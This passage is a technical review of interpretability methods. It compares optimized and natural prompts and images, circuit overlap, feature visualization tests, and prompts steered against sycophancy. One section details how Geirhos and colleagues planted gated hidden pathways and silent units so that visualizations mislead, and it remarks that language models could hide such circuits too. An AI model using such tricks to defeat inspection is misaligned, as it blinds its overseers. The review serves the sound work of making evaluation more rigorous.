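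Unreadable text also worked as training data. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions with good answers, after replacing each instruction with an unreadable version. On a broad set of benchmarks, Llama 3 70B then scored 0.748, compared with 0.760 for natural instructions, 0.627 for random tokens and 0.631 for no instruction. The model must have learned something from the connection between the unreadable instructions and their answers. In smaller models, the advantage over no instruction was only two or three points, so the good answers alone may explain most of the benefit there.

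### Same output, same meaning, same units

Each of these searches gave its prompts a reason to preserve something different.

| Study | What the search made more probable | What the prompt had to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Kervadec and colleagues | The right answer, for many subjects | The kind of fact |
| *Prompts have evil twins* | A sample of responses to a natural prompt | The distribution of responses |
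| Rakotonirina and colleagues | One exact continuation | That continuation |
| Duan and colleagues | The original passage, as a reconstruction | The content of the passage |

AutoPrompt chose five tokens only to raise the number of right answers, so its templates didn't have to keep the wording or meaning of human ones. Kervadec and colleagues also didn't match the human and machine templates by output, and the machine templates were right far more often. It is therefore not surprising that the two kinds of template activated different units. Duan and colleagues started their search with the words of the passage and rewarded strings from which a model could recover it, so the meaning was likely to survive.

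Two prompts can be similar in output, in meaning or in the units they activate, and these similarities can occur separately. For example, "The number of sides of a square is" and "The number after three is" both lead to "four" but have different meanings. Prompts can also have much the same meaning and different outputs, like the instruction about star formation and GPT-4's version of it. Even prompts with the same meaning and output may activate different units, because units also respond to grammar, tone, punctuation and wording. Among the templates of Kervadec and colleagues, no type had an average overlap with itself above 66.

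Unreadable text that activates a feature can therefore still be informative, because it may contain, among filler, a few keywords that also activate the feature in natural text.

### What shared units can't show about cause

Counting the units that two prompts share does not show which of those units affect the output. Suppose a natural prompt activates 100 units, but its answer depends on only ten of them. Prompt B activates the same ten and 90 others. Prompt C activates the 90 irrelevant units and gets the same answer from ten different ones. As a share of all the units that either prompt activates, the overlap with the natural prompt is 10 out of 190 for B, or about 5%, and 90 out of 110 for C, or about 82%. C has the higher overlap even though only B uses the same pathway as the natural prompt.

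Even natural prompts for the same task often share few of their most influential neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for *circuits*, sets of model parts responsible for a behavior, in five models on six tasks. For each example of a task, they selected the 10 percent of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The neurons selected in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's set. Yet removing this shared group hurt performance on the task by an average of 29 percentage points more than removing another task's group did.

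When Li and Subramani used larger parts (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks), they found the opposite problem. Circuits for different examples of a task shared a median of 88.6 percent of their parts, but they also shared many parts with the circuits of unrelated tasks. Removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The same two prompts could therefore show low overlap when compared by neurons and high overlap when compared by blocks. Overlap also depended on the method of estimating effects. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of larger parts with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical sets.

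These results do not cancel out the difference that Kervadec and colleagues found, because they used the same measure to compare overlap across prompt types with overlap within a type. But the results do weaken the inference from "different units" to "different pathway". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a similar problem for circuits in GPT-2 Small. Two methods found circuits that overlapped strongly with those found by direct interventions, but one method's circuits often reproduced the model's behavior better. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap can't replace disrupting everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behavior survives.

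A difference in internal states shows even less than a difference in active units. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes pairs of prompts that had the same answer and differed only in the separator between the question and the answer, such as an arrow or a colon. For translation prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between the states at these separators grew from 0.7 in the first layer to 4.2 in the last. If changing the punctuation changes the state at every layer, a garbled prompt will change it too.

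Melamed and colleagues applied the search from *Prompts have evil twins* to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. In each layer, they set to zero the units whose average values differed most between garbled and natural prompts, then checked how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. If garbled prompts had a separate pathway through these units, the change should be larger for them. In most layers, the change was about the same for both kinds of prompt, and larger than when they set random units to zero.

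This is better evidence than overlap because it measures an effect on the output. But it doesn't show that the two kinds of prompt use the same pathway. The same units could have different functions in the two cases, and setting several units to zero can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with what those units normally do.

Melamed and colleagues also tracked the model's predictions across layers by applying its output layer to each intermediate state. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a garbled prompt and its natural counterpart were similar in the early layers, moved apart in the middle and came together sharply in the last few. The search guaranteed the similarity at the end by choosing prompts with matching outputs. The early similarity may only mean that neither state contains much of a prediction yet. The gap in the middle is more interesting, but it could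 mean either that the model computes the same answer in two ways or that it does the same computation alongside unrelated differences that later layers ignore.

Kervadec and colleagues suggested that human and machine prompts become more alike as models grow. They based this on comparing two models that are very small by current standards, and none of these later studies repeated the overlap measurement on larger ones.

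## Comparing the internal paths of optimized and natural images

A garbled prompt and a natural one put a language model in different internal states, but so do two natural prompts, whether they are about the same thing or unrelated things. The size of the difference therefore means little without a scale. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used such a scale for image classifiers to test whether a network processes optimized images in the same way as natural ones.

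*Feature visualization* is the image version of searching for optimized text. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient to raise a chosen unit's activation. Optimized and natural inputs are easier to compare for images because each unit in a classifier's last layer stands for a known class, such as "feather", so researchers know which photographs to use.

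### A unit that detects feathers but displays a donut

Geirhos and colleagues first built a network whose visualizations were certain to mislead. They started with Inception-V1, an older Google classifier trained on more than a million labeled photographs from the ImageNet collection, and wired together six units:

- F is an existing unit that responds to feathers.
- D is an existing unit that responds to donuts.
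- E is a small added classifier that reads the input image. It outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization run.
- B is a gate that lets D's activation through only when E is 0.
- C is a gate that lets F's activation through only when E is 1.
- A adds the outputs of B and C.

The gates work by subtracting a constant k, which has to be at least as large as any activation of D or F:

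B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The table shows the result for some made-up activations, with k = 100.

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise at the start of a search | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Finished visualization | 0 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

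A behaves exactly like the feather unit on photographs but like the donut unit during a search. The gradient reaches the pixels only through D during the search, so optimizing an image to maximize A produces a picture of a donut.

The trick depends on E, which classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly. Its task is easy because a visualization run starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. E was just as accurate when Geirhos and colleagues turned off the random shifts, rotations and scale changes normally applied during a search, although turning them off changed the visualizations a lot.

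They then gave every unit in the last layer its own circuit, so that each unit produced the visualization of a unit 100 places away. Every last-layer visualization was wrong, but the network's accuracy fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. E's occasional mistakes account for the loss. In another version, they replaced D with a filter with the Mona Lisa built into its weights, and the visualization showed a distorted Mona Lisa.

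The route through D is a hidden pathway, like the extra term in the toy model with two numbers. A's top dataset examples would still be feathers, so a researcher who compared them with the optimized image would notice the conflict. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always looking at both, but they add that someone who controls the network could make the top dataset examples misleading too.

A similar circuit should be possible in a language model, since it would only have to distinguish optimized input from natural input. The probes that Melamed and colleagues trained on internal activations do this with high accuracy for garbled prompts. A fluency limit would make such a circuit harder to build, because the optimized text would look more like natural text.

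### Silent units

The other method needs no classifier. Geirhos and colleagues added a second term to the output of each unit in a layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier. They set the term's threshold high enough that the term stays at zero on natural images. Visualizations usually push activations far beyond their natural range, so during a search the term switches on and determines what the image looks like. The toy model's max(0, y − 3) works in the same way.

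All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy did not change. The network also gave the same predictions as the original on all 5,878 photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise made no difference. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a search might avoid the trick by stopping at a moderate activation, although a designer who expected this could adapt.

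Both methods require tampering with the network. They prove that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to its behavior on photographs, but not that this happens in ordinary networks.

### The layer-similarity test

To look for the problem in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in an unmodified Inception-V1:

1. Pick some classes, produce several visualizations of each, and collect photographs that the network classifies correctly.
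2. Run the network on every image and record all the activations in each layer.
3. For a pair of images, compute the rank correlation between their activations in a layer. This measures whether the same units are relatively high or low in both, regardless of the exact values.
4. Average the correlations over pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), pairs of photographs from different classes (s_diff), and pairs of a photograph and a visualization of the same class (s_opt).
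5. Rescale the last average: score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A visualization scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the three averages in a layer were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, the score would be 0.2.

The largest layer has 802,816 values, and a full comparison of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used ten random classes with ten visualizations each, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs.

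The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. The late rise is only weak evidence of similar processing, because the search maximized a unit in the last layer, and different activations in earlier layers can produce the same activation there. Low scores in the first few layers could be harmless, since a good visualization might use different colors or textures from a photograph, but the scores were also low in middle layers whose units respond to things like parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

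To check whether any unusual image would score badly, they recomputed s_same and s_diff with photographs from two other collections, one of them the set of objects from outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than photographs and visualizations were. This makes ordinary unfamiliarity a less likely explanation, but both images in each new pair came from the same unfamiliar collection. A closer control would compare a photograph with a drawing of the same thing, so that only one is unusual.

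A low score also doesn't prove that a visualization misrepresents what activates its unit. Photographs of airplanes share skies and runways, and a visualization without them could still accurately show what is needed to activate the airplane unit. The test counts every unit in a layer, whether or not the class score depends on it, as did the overlap measurements on language models.

Geirhos and colleagues say that a visualization must pass the test to be trustworthy, but that passing is not enough. Their example is a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. The test could also miss a narrow hidden pathway, because a single unit that is active only on optimized images would hardly affect a correlation across 800,000 values.

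### Why a maximum reveals so little

Better images would still leave some problems, because even a perfect search only finds where a unit's activation is highest. Suppose two units respond only to how much of an image feathers cover. One stays at 0 until feathers cover half the image and then rises steadily to 1. The other rises steadily to 1 by the time they cover half and stays there.

| Share of the image covered by feathers | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
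|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the late unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of the early unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A search for the least and most activating images can return x = 0 and x = 1 for both units, with activations of 0 and 1, even though the units differ everywhere in between. At x = 0.5, one unit is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum, so any prediction based on the search results will be off by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

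Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any unit and any rule that predicts its activations from its highest and lowest points, there is another unit with the same highest and lowest points for which the rule is wrong by at least half the unit's range on some input. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint. This holds even if the unit is known to belong to a trained neural network, or its activation is known to only rise as the input increases. The highest and lowest points aren't even enough to guarantee a correct answer about whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

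The theorem does not always apply when we know more about the unit. In the example, if the activation could never rise faster than x, it would have to equal x throughout to get from 0 to 1. Knowing that it follows a straight line would also be enough to determine it. But with two inputs, knowing that the activation is linear is not enough. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but they differ at (1, 1), where x₁ is 1 and 1 − x₂ is 0.

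There is slight evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed direction in the first steps of a search. Units with smaller changes tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. A measure of how straight the whole search path was showed no relationship with interpretability.

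The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that visualizations are useless for the units that training produces. In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, people who used visualizations to judge which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit did better than chance. This result is compatible with the theorem, but it means their success depended on facts about those units that a visualization can't reveal.

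The argument extends to top dataset examples and should apply equally to optimized text. EPO's frontier adds some texts with lower activations, but leaves the feature's response to almost all other text unknown. To learn what a feature does in its middle range, researchers have to run the model on text that moderately activates the feature.

### Matching the activations of real images

To get more natural images, some newer methods search for a prompt that makes an image generator produce a strongly activating picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that going through a prompt loses information. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that a viewer also can't tell how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator. The same doubt applies to optimized text that another language model has filled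 in.

VITAL uses no generator and does not maximize activation. It adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real images:

1. Choose 50 reference images. For a class, these are random photographs of it. For a unit inside the network, they are the pieces of photographs that activate it most.
2. Run the network on the references. In each chosen layer, take each channel, meaning one filter's responses at every position in the image, and sort its values. Average the sorted lists across the references.
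3. Sort the generated image's values in the same way and adjust its pixels to reduce the squared differences from the average lists.

Sorting discards position, so the image needs the right amount of each feature, but the features can be anywhere. If photographs of dogs usually show two ears, an image covered in ears would have too many high values in the channels that respond to ears. Such repeated patterns are common in older visualizations.

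For units inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. Without this step, a visualization for a unit that detects beaks could include grass because birds often stand on it.

The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with text. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features a network computes for generated and real images, and lower values mean the features are more alike.

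| Images | ResNet-50 picks the intended class | CLIP picks the intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 69.1% | |
| Fourier, a standard maximizing method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO, a newer maximizing method | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion, which also uses feature statistics | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well images matched a class name or a set of reference images, and to describe some of the images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks.

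Some of these measures are more independent of the method than others. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is "aligned with our objective", since VITAL directly matches features of real images. ResNet-50's own classifications have the same weakness. The results from CLIP and from people are better evidence, but they measure whether an image is recognizable, not whether it shows what the network relies on. VITAL's references for a class are ordinary photographs of that class, so it could easily produce the cow on grass.

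When Görgün and colleagues visualized the "agaric" class in the usual way, the image showed whole mushrooms. Weighting the activations by their estimated contribution to the class left little except the cap and the color of the spore print. They describe a trade-off between making an image understandable to people and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning.

The main experiments in *VITAL* did not include the layer-similarity test. VITAL's images would probably do better on it than older visualizations, but that result would need careful interpretation.

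### Optimizing for the test itself

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) did run a version of the test on images that it had optimized to have natural activations. The method starts from a photograph x₀ and looks for an image x that maximizes

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where f is the target's activation and h is the list of activations in a chosen layer, usually an early one. The second term has the same role as EPO's fluency penalty, but it applies to the network's internal state instead of the input.

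With a suitable λ, the resulting images scored above 1, meaning they were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The paper calls these images "super-natural". With λ at zero, the score fell toward that of ordinary visualizations. When λ was too high, the similarity was excellent in early layers but declined in later ones.

An image can score above 1 by matching the average of its class, so such a score is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part shared by the whole class and an equally variable part of its own. Two photographs in the class then have a correlation of 0.5, and an image with only the shared part would have a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. If photographs of different classes had a correlation of zero, that image would score 1.41, even though no real photograph looks like it.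 Very predictable text can be untypical of natural text for a similar reason.

Putting the test into the objective makes a high score weaker evidence. An accentuated image starts from a photograph, which would already score about 1 if it belonged to the right class, and the penalty limits how far its activations can move from the photograph's. A high score would be more informative for an ordinary visualization, which starts from noise and has no such penalty. The result for accentuated images isn't completely circular, because the penalty uses one layer and one photograph, while the test covers all layers and other photographs of the class. *Feature Accentuation* also found that images could score well without staying especially close to their starting photograph.

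The constraint can still improve the method. An image whose activations stay within their natural range can't switch on a silent unit that depends on an extreme value in the constrained layer. But researchers would then need other evidence that the image is informative, which they could get by leaving some layers out of the objective and testing only those. This should be possible with VITAL, since Görgün and colleagues report that matching just the first and last blocks of ResNet-50 was enough to produce high-quality images. The test could then use the middle blocks and photographs that were not references.

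Another option is to measure whether the images help people predict the network's behavior. *Feature Accentuation* asked people which of two similar photographs would strongly activate a feature. They were right 50.3 percent of the time with no explanation, 55.9 percent with top dataset examples, and 58.4 percent with accentuated images. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for its images, but each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The accentuated images improved people's predictions at most slightly, even though they scored above natural images in the comparison of internal paths.

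Even when the network processes an optimized image like a natural one, the resulting explanation of the original photograph can be wrong. Maximizing "school bus" starting from a photograph of an iguana adds parts that look like a school bus, although the network detected nothing like them in the original. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask to show which areas of the original mattered to the feature.

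### What a version for text would need

A version of the test for optimized text would need two natural baselines. The upper one would come from pairs of natural passages that both activate the feature, and the lower one from pairs in which only one passage does. Several other things would have to match:

- **Length and position.** A language model's state depends on how much text comes before a token. If the optimized text has twelve tokens and activates the feature on the last one, the natural passages should do the same.
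- **Topic.** Otherwise, two passages about magnets could look similar because of their subject, whether or not they activate the feature in the same way.
- **Activation.** A text that activates the feature twice as strongly as any natural passage will differ from natural passages for that reason alone. Researchers could use texts from earlier in the search, when the activation was still in the natural range.
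- **Type of trigger.** A feature that responds to both citations and Korean text needs a separate upper baseline for each.

Natural passages with their words shuffled would also be a useful control. If they scored as low as the optimized text, that text's low score might reflect only unfamiliar word order.

Most text features have layers both before and after them, which is an advantage over the last-layer units in the image study. The similarity between optimized and natural text in earlier layers would indicate whether both activate the feature in the same way, and their similarity in later layers whether the model processes them in the same way afterward.

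No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on text optimized to activate a feature. Melamed and colleagues came closest with a layer-by-layer comparison, but they searched for text that matched an output rather than text that activated a feature. Their comparison also had no natural baselines, so when predictions for a garbled prompt and its natural counterpart diverge in the middle layers, we can't tell whether predictions for a paraphrase would have diverged as much.

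In baseline tests, their probes did little better than chance at separating two groups of natural prompts, or natural prompts from randomly generated ones. The second result is odd if the random prompts were strings of random tokens, which should be easy to distinguish from English. In any case, a probe can succeed using only one consistent difference, so its accuracy on garbled prompts doesn't show how similar the rest of the processing is.

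Melamed and colleagues have more than 500 pairs of prompts for each model, which is most of what a proper comparison would require. Adding a paraphrase and an unrelated prompt of the same length to each pair would supply both baselines. Researchers could also run the test on models with planted pathways, where they know which inputs take the detour, to find out how large a detour has to be before it shows up in the correlation.

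## Prompts optimized on an internal direction and tested on behavior

Another test is to optimize text for an internal target and then measure the model's behavior, which is not part of the search score. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) does this for three unwanted habits: sycophancy, hallucination, and preferring a quick reward to a better one later. Its two methods, RESGA and SAEGA, look for prompts that move the model's state away from a direction associated with the habit.

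The sycophancy questions come from a set published by Anthropic. A user describes themselves and their opinions, then asks a question with two possible answers, labeled A and B. The score is the percentage of questions where the model gives the answer that matches the user's views.

### Building the directions

RESGA (residual gradient ascent) takes the model's state e(x) at one layer, which is layer 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. Its direction is a difference of averages:

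v = (average e(x) on examples with the habit) − (average e(x) on examples without it)

SAEGA (sparse autoencoder gradient ascent) compares the average activation of each SAE latent on the same two sets of examples. It keeps the 20 latents with the largest differences, positive or negative, and adds up their encoder directions, weighting each by that latent's difference. A latent that averages 5 on sycophantic examples and 2 on the others has a weight of 3, while one that averages 1 on sycophantic examples and 4 on the others has a weight of −3.

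Both directions also pick up anything else that differs between the two sets. If more of the sycophantic examples end in "(A)", for instance, v will partly represent the letter A.

### The search score and the choice of prompt

A prompt t is scored by

L(t) = −(e(t) · v) / ‖e(t)‖ − λC(t),

where C is the prompt's mean cross-entropy, as in EPO. EPO also does the searching, with eight-token prompts, a population of 100 and 1,000 rounds. In each round, the program appends the candidates to a batch of training questions and reads the state at the last token, so a prompt has to work in many contexts.

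The first term divides by the length of e(t), so it depends only on the angle between the state and v. The search can therefore improve the score without reducing the state's component along v. Suppose v has length 1 and a state has a component of 3 along v and 4 at right angles to it. The state's length is 5, and the first term is −0.6. If a prompt raises the other component to 20, the first term improves to about −0.15, although the component along v is still 3. This can affect the answer, because later layers also rescale the state, but it would also weaken the influence of everything else in the state.

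The search returns many prompts that trade off fluency against movement away from v to different degrees. Saini and colleagues tested them on held-out questions, measuring how much and how consistently each prompt reduced the habit. They also report their results on held-out validation questions and don't describe a third set. If they chose the best of many prompts on the same questions they used to report its score, the result would look somewhat better than it is.

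### Results for sycophancy

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 72.48% | 86.00% | 82.00% |
| Handwritten instruction | 70.50% | 72.00% | 80.00% |
| Vector added to the state | 54.50% | 79.00% | 80.00% |
| GCG, optimizing the answers directly | 55.83% | 73.50% | 58.70% |
| ProTeGi, prompts rewritten by GPT-4o | 54.77% | 56.13% | 71.51% |
| RESGA | 49.86% | 50.63% | 62.65% |
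| SAEGA | 49.84% | 49.95% | 70.70% |
| Same search with a random direction | 74.13% | 84.56% | 81.47% |

On Llama and Qwen, both methods end up at almost exactly 50 percent. They are much less effective on Gemma, where optimizing the answers directly works better than either.

A score of 50 percent means that the model agrees and disagrees with users equally often, and a much lower score would mean that it tends to contradict them. Treating 50 percent as neutral assumes that the model would independently agree with half of the users. If it would independently agree with 60 percent of them, it would score 60 percent without any sycophancy.

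### What the random direction rules out

EPO can find text that moves the state far along almost any direction, including a random one. Eight strange tokens just before the answer could also disrupt the model enough to change its choices, regardless of the search direction. The random-direction control tests for this. On Llama it gave 74.13 percent, slightly worse than no prompt, so the drop to 49.86 percent depended on the direction. If the researchers chose the random-direction prompts on held-out questions too, the control also makes lucky selection unlikely to explain such a large drop.

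The prompts for random directions did raise Gemma's error rate on the hallucination test, from 57.97 to 84.70 percent. That test uses multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Saini and colleagues give only one figure per model and task, so it isn't clear how much the result varies between random directions.

The control also can't show which property of v changed the answers. A random direction has little to do with either sycophancy or the letter A, so if v represents both, the control will give the same result whichever one was responsible.

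### Different ways to score 50 percent

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used questions from the same Anthropic collection and say that the answer showing the target behavior is randomly labeled A or B. With balanced labels, at least three kinds of model would score 50 percent:

| What the model does | Agrees when the user's answer is A | Agrees when it is B | Total score | Chooses the same answer after a label swap |
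|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own views | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always answers B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the first model has stopped being sycophantic in a useful way, and the last column shows how to identify it. Researchers can ask each question twice, swapping the texts of A and B the second time, and count how often the model chooses the same text. The total score is not enough, because with balanced labels a model that always answers B scores 50 percent both times.

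Results this close to 50 percent are a reason to run this test. The search rewards moving as far as possible from v and does not aim for neutral, so if the prompts were making the model more willing to disagree, we might expect some of them to overshoot neutral. Saini and colleagues interpret the results as successful neutralization, but they also describe the behavior under SAEGA as statistically indistinguishable from random choice, which fits the third row at least as well as the first.

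### Prompts that insert the letter "B"

Saini and colleagues found that some prompts, particularly from RESGA, contain the label of the answer they promote. One ends in "apol al al b". They attribute these prompts' effect on the answer to *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated patterns by copying earlier tokens. A "B" shortly before the answer makes another "B" more likely, without requiring any change in how the model processes the question.

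The published examples suggest that this isn't limited to RESGA. For the short-term reward task on Llama, SAEGA's example begins "Radi Answerologists: B You", and RESGA's begins "Transition B to". SAEGA scored 31.5 percent on this task, down from 54 percent with no prompt. If the labels are balanced, answering B every time would give 50 percent, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

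It is unclear whether the answer letters are balanced here. Saini and colleagues say that the sycophantic answer is often A and that copying "B" corrects for a skew in the data. If the unwanted answer were A on 68 percent of the reward questions, a model that always answered B would score 32 percent.

Their layer-by-layer analysis raises the same issue. To measure sycophancy, they apply the model's output layer to its intermediate states and subtract the logit of B from the logit of A. With balanced labels, even a completely sycophantic model should average about zero, because it would choose each letter equally often. They report a growing preference for A without a prompt. This preference must come from a bias toward the letter, an imbalance in the labels, or a selection of questions on which A is the sycophantic answer. RESGA pushes the measure strongly toward B in the middle layers, as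 one would expect from a push toward a letter. SAEGA keeps it near zero throughout, which fits a model with no clear preference between the answers.

The study does not report a test with swapped labels. It also measures behavior only by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, so it does not show whether the prompts make the model less sycophantic when it writes its own replies.

### A related study that did swap the options

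Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran the missing test on injected vectors. They built a sycophancy direction from 450 questions of the same kind, with the sycophantic answer labeled A in exactly half. They added the direction to the internal state of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and tested it on 300 other questions. Agreement is the average probability of the sycophantic answer, counting only the two options. The last column shows how far the vector moved the log-probability of A relative to B.

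| Tokens where the vector was added | Strength | Agreement | Shift toward A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.83 | |
| All | −3 | 0.57 | −3.41 |
| All | +3 | 0.65 | +3.53 |
| Question only | −3 | 0.57 | −3.39 |
| Question only | +3 | 0.65 | +3.36 |
| Answer turn only | −3 | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Answer turn only | +3 | 0.84 | +0.16 |
| All, with options swapped | −3 | 0.66 | +1.22 |
| All, with options swapped | +3 | 0.69 | −1.41 |

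Agreement fell toward 0.5 whether the vector was supposed to decrease or increase sycophancy. Both strengths pushed the model toward one of the options regardless of what the user believed. The unsteered model already agreed with most users, so these pushes mostly reduced agreement. Someone who tested only the negative strength could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it had made the model more neutral.

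Swapping the texts of answers A and B changed the shift from +3.53 to −1.41 nats. If only the letter mattered, the shift would have stayed the same. The text originally at A was "Agree" on 200 of the 300 questions, with "Disagree" at B. If the effects of text and letter simply add, the figures imply a shift of about 2.5 nats toward the text originally at A and 1.1 toward the letter A.

Saini and colleagues report that SAEGA's prompts make words like "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely, which they interpret as polite disagreement. But if the prompts push the model away from "Agree" in general, they would make it more sycophantic when a user rejects a statement, because the sycophantic answer is then "Disagree".

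Yang and colleagues also show that a random-direction control can miss this problem. On SmolLM3-3B, three random directions of the same size moved the preference between A and B by at most 0.5 nats, so the sycophancy direction passed the control easily. Yet much of its effect on the multiple-choice score came from pushing the model toward one option.

The direction can still affect behavior. On 20 open-ended requests for agreement or praise, adding it at strength +3 raised the average sycophancy rating, as judged by another language model, from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100. The random directions raised it to only 27.0 on average. Adding the sycophancy direction at strength −3 lowered the rating from 23.0 to 16.8, a change small enough that it could be chance.

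Balancing the labels when building the direction is evidently not enough. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* across 40 sets of questions, including ones on sycophancy and short-term rewards. They randomized the labels, but their vectors still often worked better when the target answer had one particular letter, and the favored letter varied between sets. This bias affects how easily a vector changes the answer, so it is separate from the ordinary preference for certain option letters, which *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) measures by reordering the options.

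### Counting active latents

Saini and colleagues also checked whether their methods put the model in an unnatural state. They ran an SAE on the model's internal states and counted the latents active on each token. About 50 were active with no intervention, and more than 150 were active after adding a vector directly. SAEGA's prompts activated 50 to 60, and RESGA's activated more than SAEGA's but fewer than the added vector. They conclude that SAEGA preserves the model's natural activation structure.

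The jump to 150 active latents is good evidence that the injected vector produced an unusual state. A normal count is much weaker evidence that the state is normal, because it doesn't show which latents are active. A prompt could activate 50 entirely different latents, in combinations that never occur in natural text, without changing the count. Comparing the set of active latents with the sets found on natural text would be a more informative check.

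An SAE can also misrepresent the state. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs trained to use too few latents at a time develop latents that mix correlated features, so one active latent may represent several features. The count also omits any part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The comparison between SAEGA and RESGA has a further weakness because SAEGA's target is made from SAE latents. Saini and colleagues also cite in SAEGA's favor that it suppresses the latents most associated with sycophancy, but this is close to what the search optimized for. Prompts of random tokens would be a useful baseline. If they also left about 50 latents active, the count would reflect the difference between using text and editing the state more than it would reflect SAEGA.

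A prompt can work through the wrong mechanism even when the model's internal state is completely natural. Models routinely copy when processing ordinary text, so a prompt that works by repeating "B" need not use any unusual part of the network. Checks for natural activations can also miss hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports that distance from natural activations does not identify interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism.

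### Fluency without readability

Most of the effective prompts were unreadable despite the penalty. Many were fragments in several languages, and SAEGA's example for sycophancy on Llama combines the German word "geschichten" with "in the code" and "Step2". Saini and colleagues define fluency as the cross-entropy that the model assigns to the prompt, not as readability or correct grammar, and they set no upper limit on that cross-entropy. They report that adding the prompts before ordinary Wikipedia text changed the text's perplexity only slightly, from 12.56 to 12.07 on Llama and from 10.88 to 12.48 on Qwen. This shows that the prompts don't badly disrupt the model's predictions for later text, but not that the prompts themselves are plausible.

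A readable prompt can be just as hard to interpret. RESGA's example for sycophancy on Llama, "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," is good English but has no apparent connection to flattery.

Starting the search from a relevant sentence gave more natural results. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." scored 71.15 percent, and the search turned it into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which scored 51.72 percent. Both prompts give the same advice about misconceptions, so the difference of about 19 points must come from the small changes in wording, such as the added "question." or the missing "respectfully". Testing those changes one at a time, with the answer labels in both orders, would show which of them matters and whether it affects the model's opinion or only its choice of letter.

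## Removing or transplanting a feature, and why a successful test can mislead

A prompt optimized on an internal direction can change a model's answers through something other than the target feature, such as a letter that the model copies. To check for this, researchers can change the feature's activation while the model runs. If the feature is responsible, removing it from a run on the optimized prompt should eliminate the prompt's effect on the output, and transplanting its activation into a run on natural text should reproduce that effect.

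A feature can pass both the removal and transplant tests even when most of the text's effect comes through a hidden pathway, or when the feature's high activation on the text has no effect on the output.

### The edits and what to compare them with

Let s be the model's state at the token where the feature is active, and let v be the feature's direction, with length 1. The activation is v · s. The two edits are:

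- **Removal:** replace s with s − (v · s)v.
- **Transplant:** replace s with s + (a − v · s)v, where a is the feature's activation on the other text.

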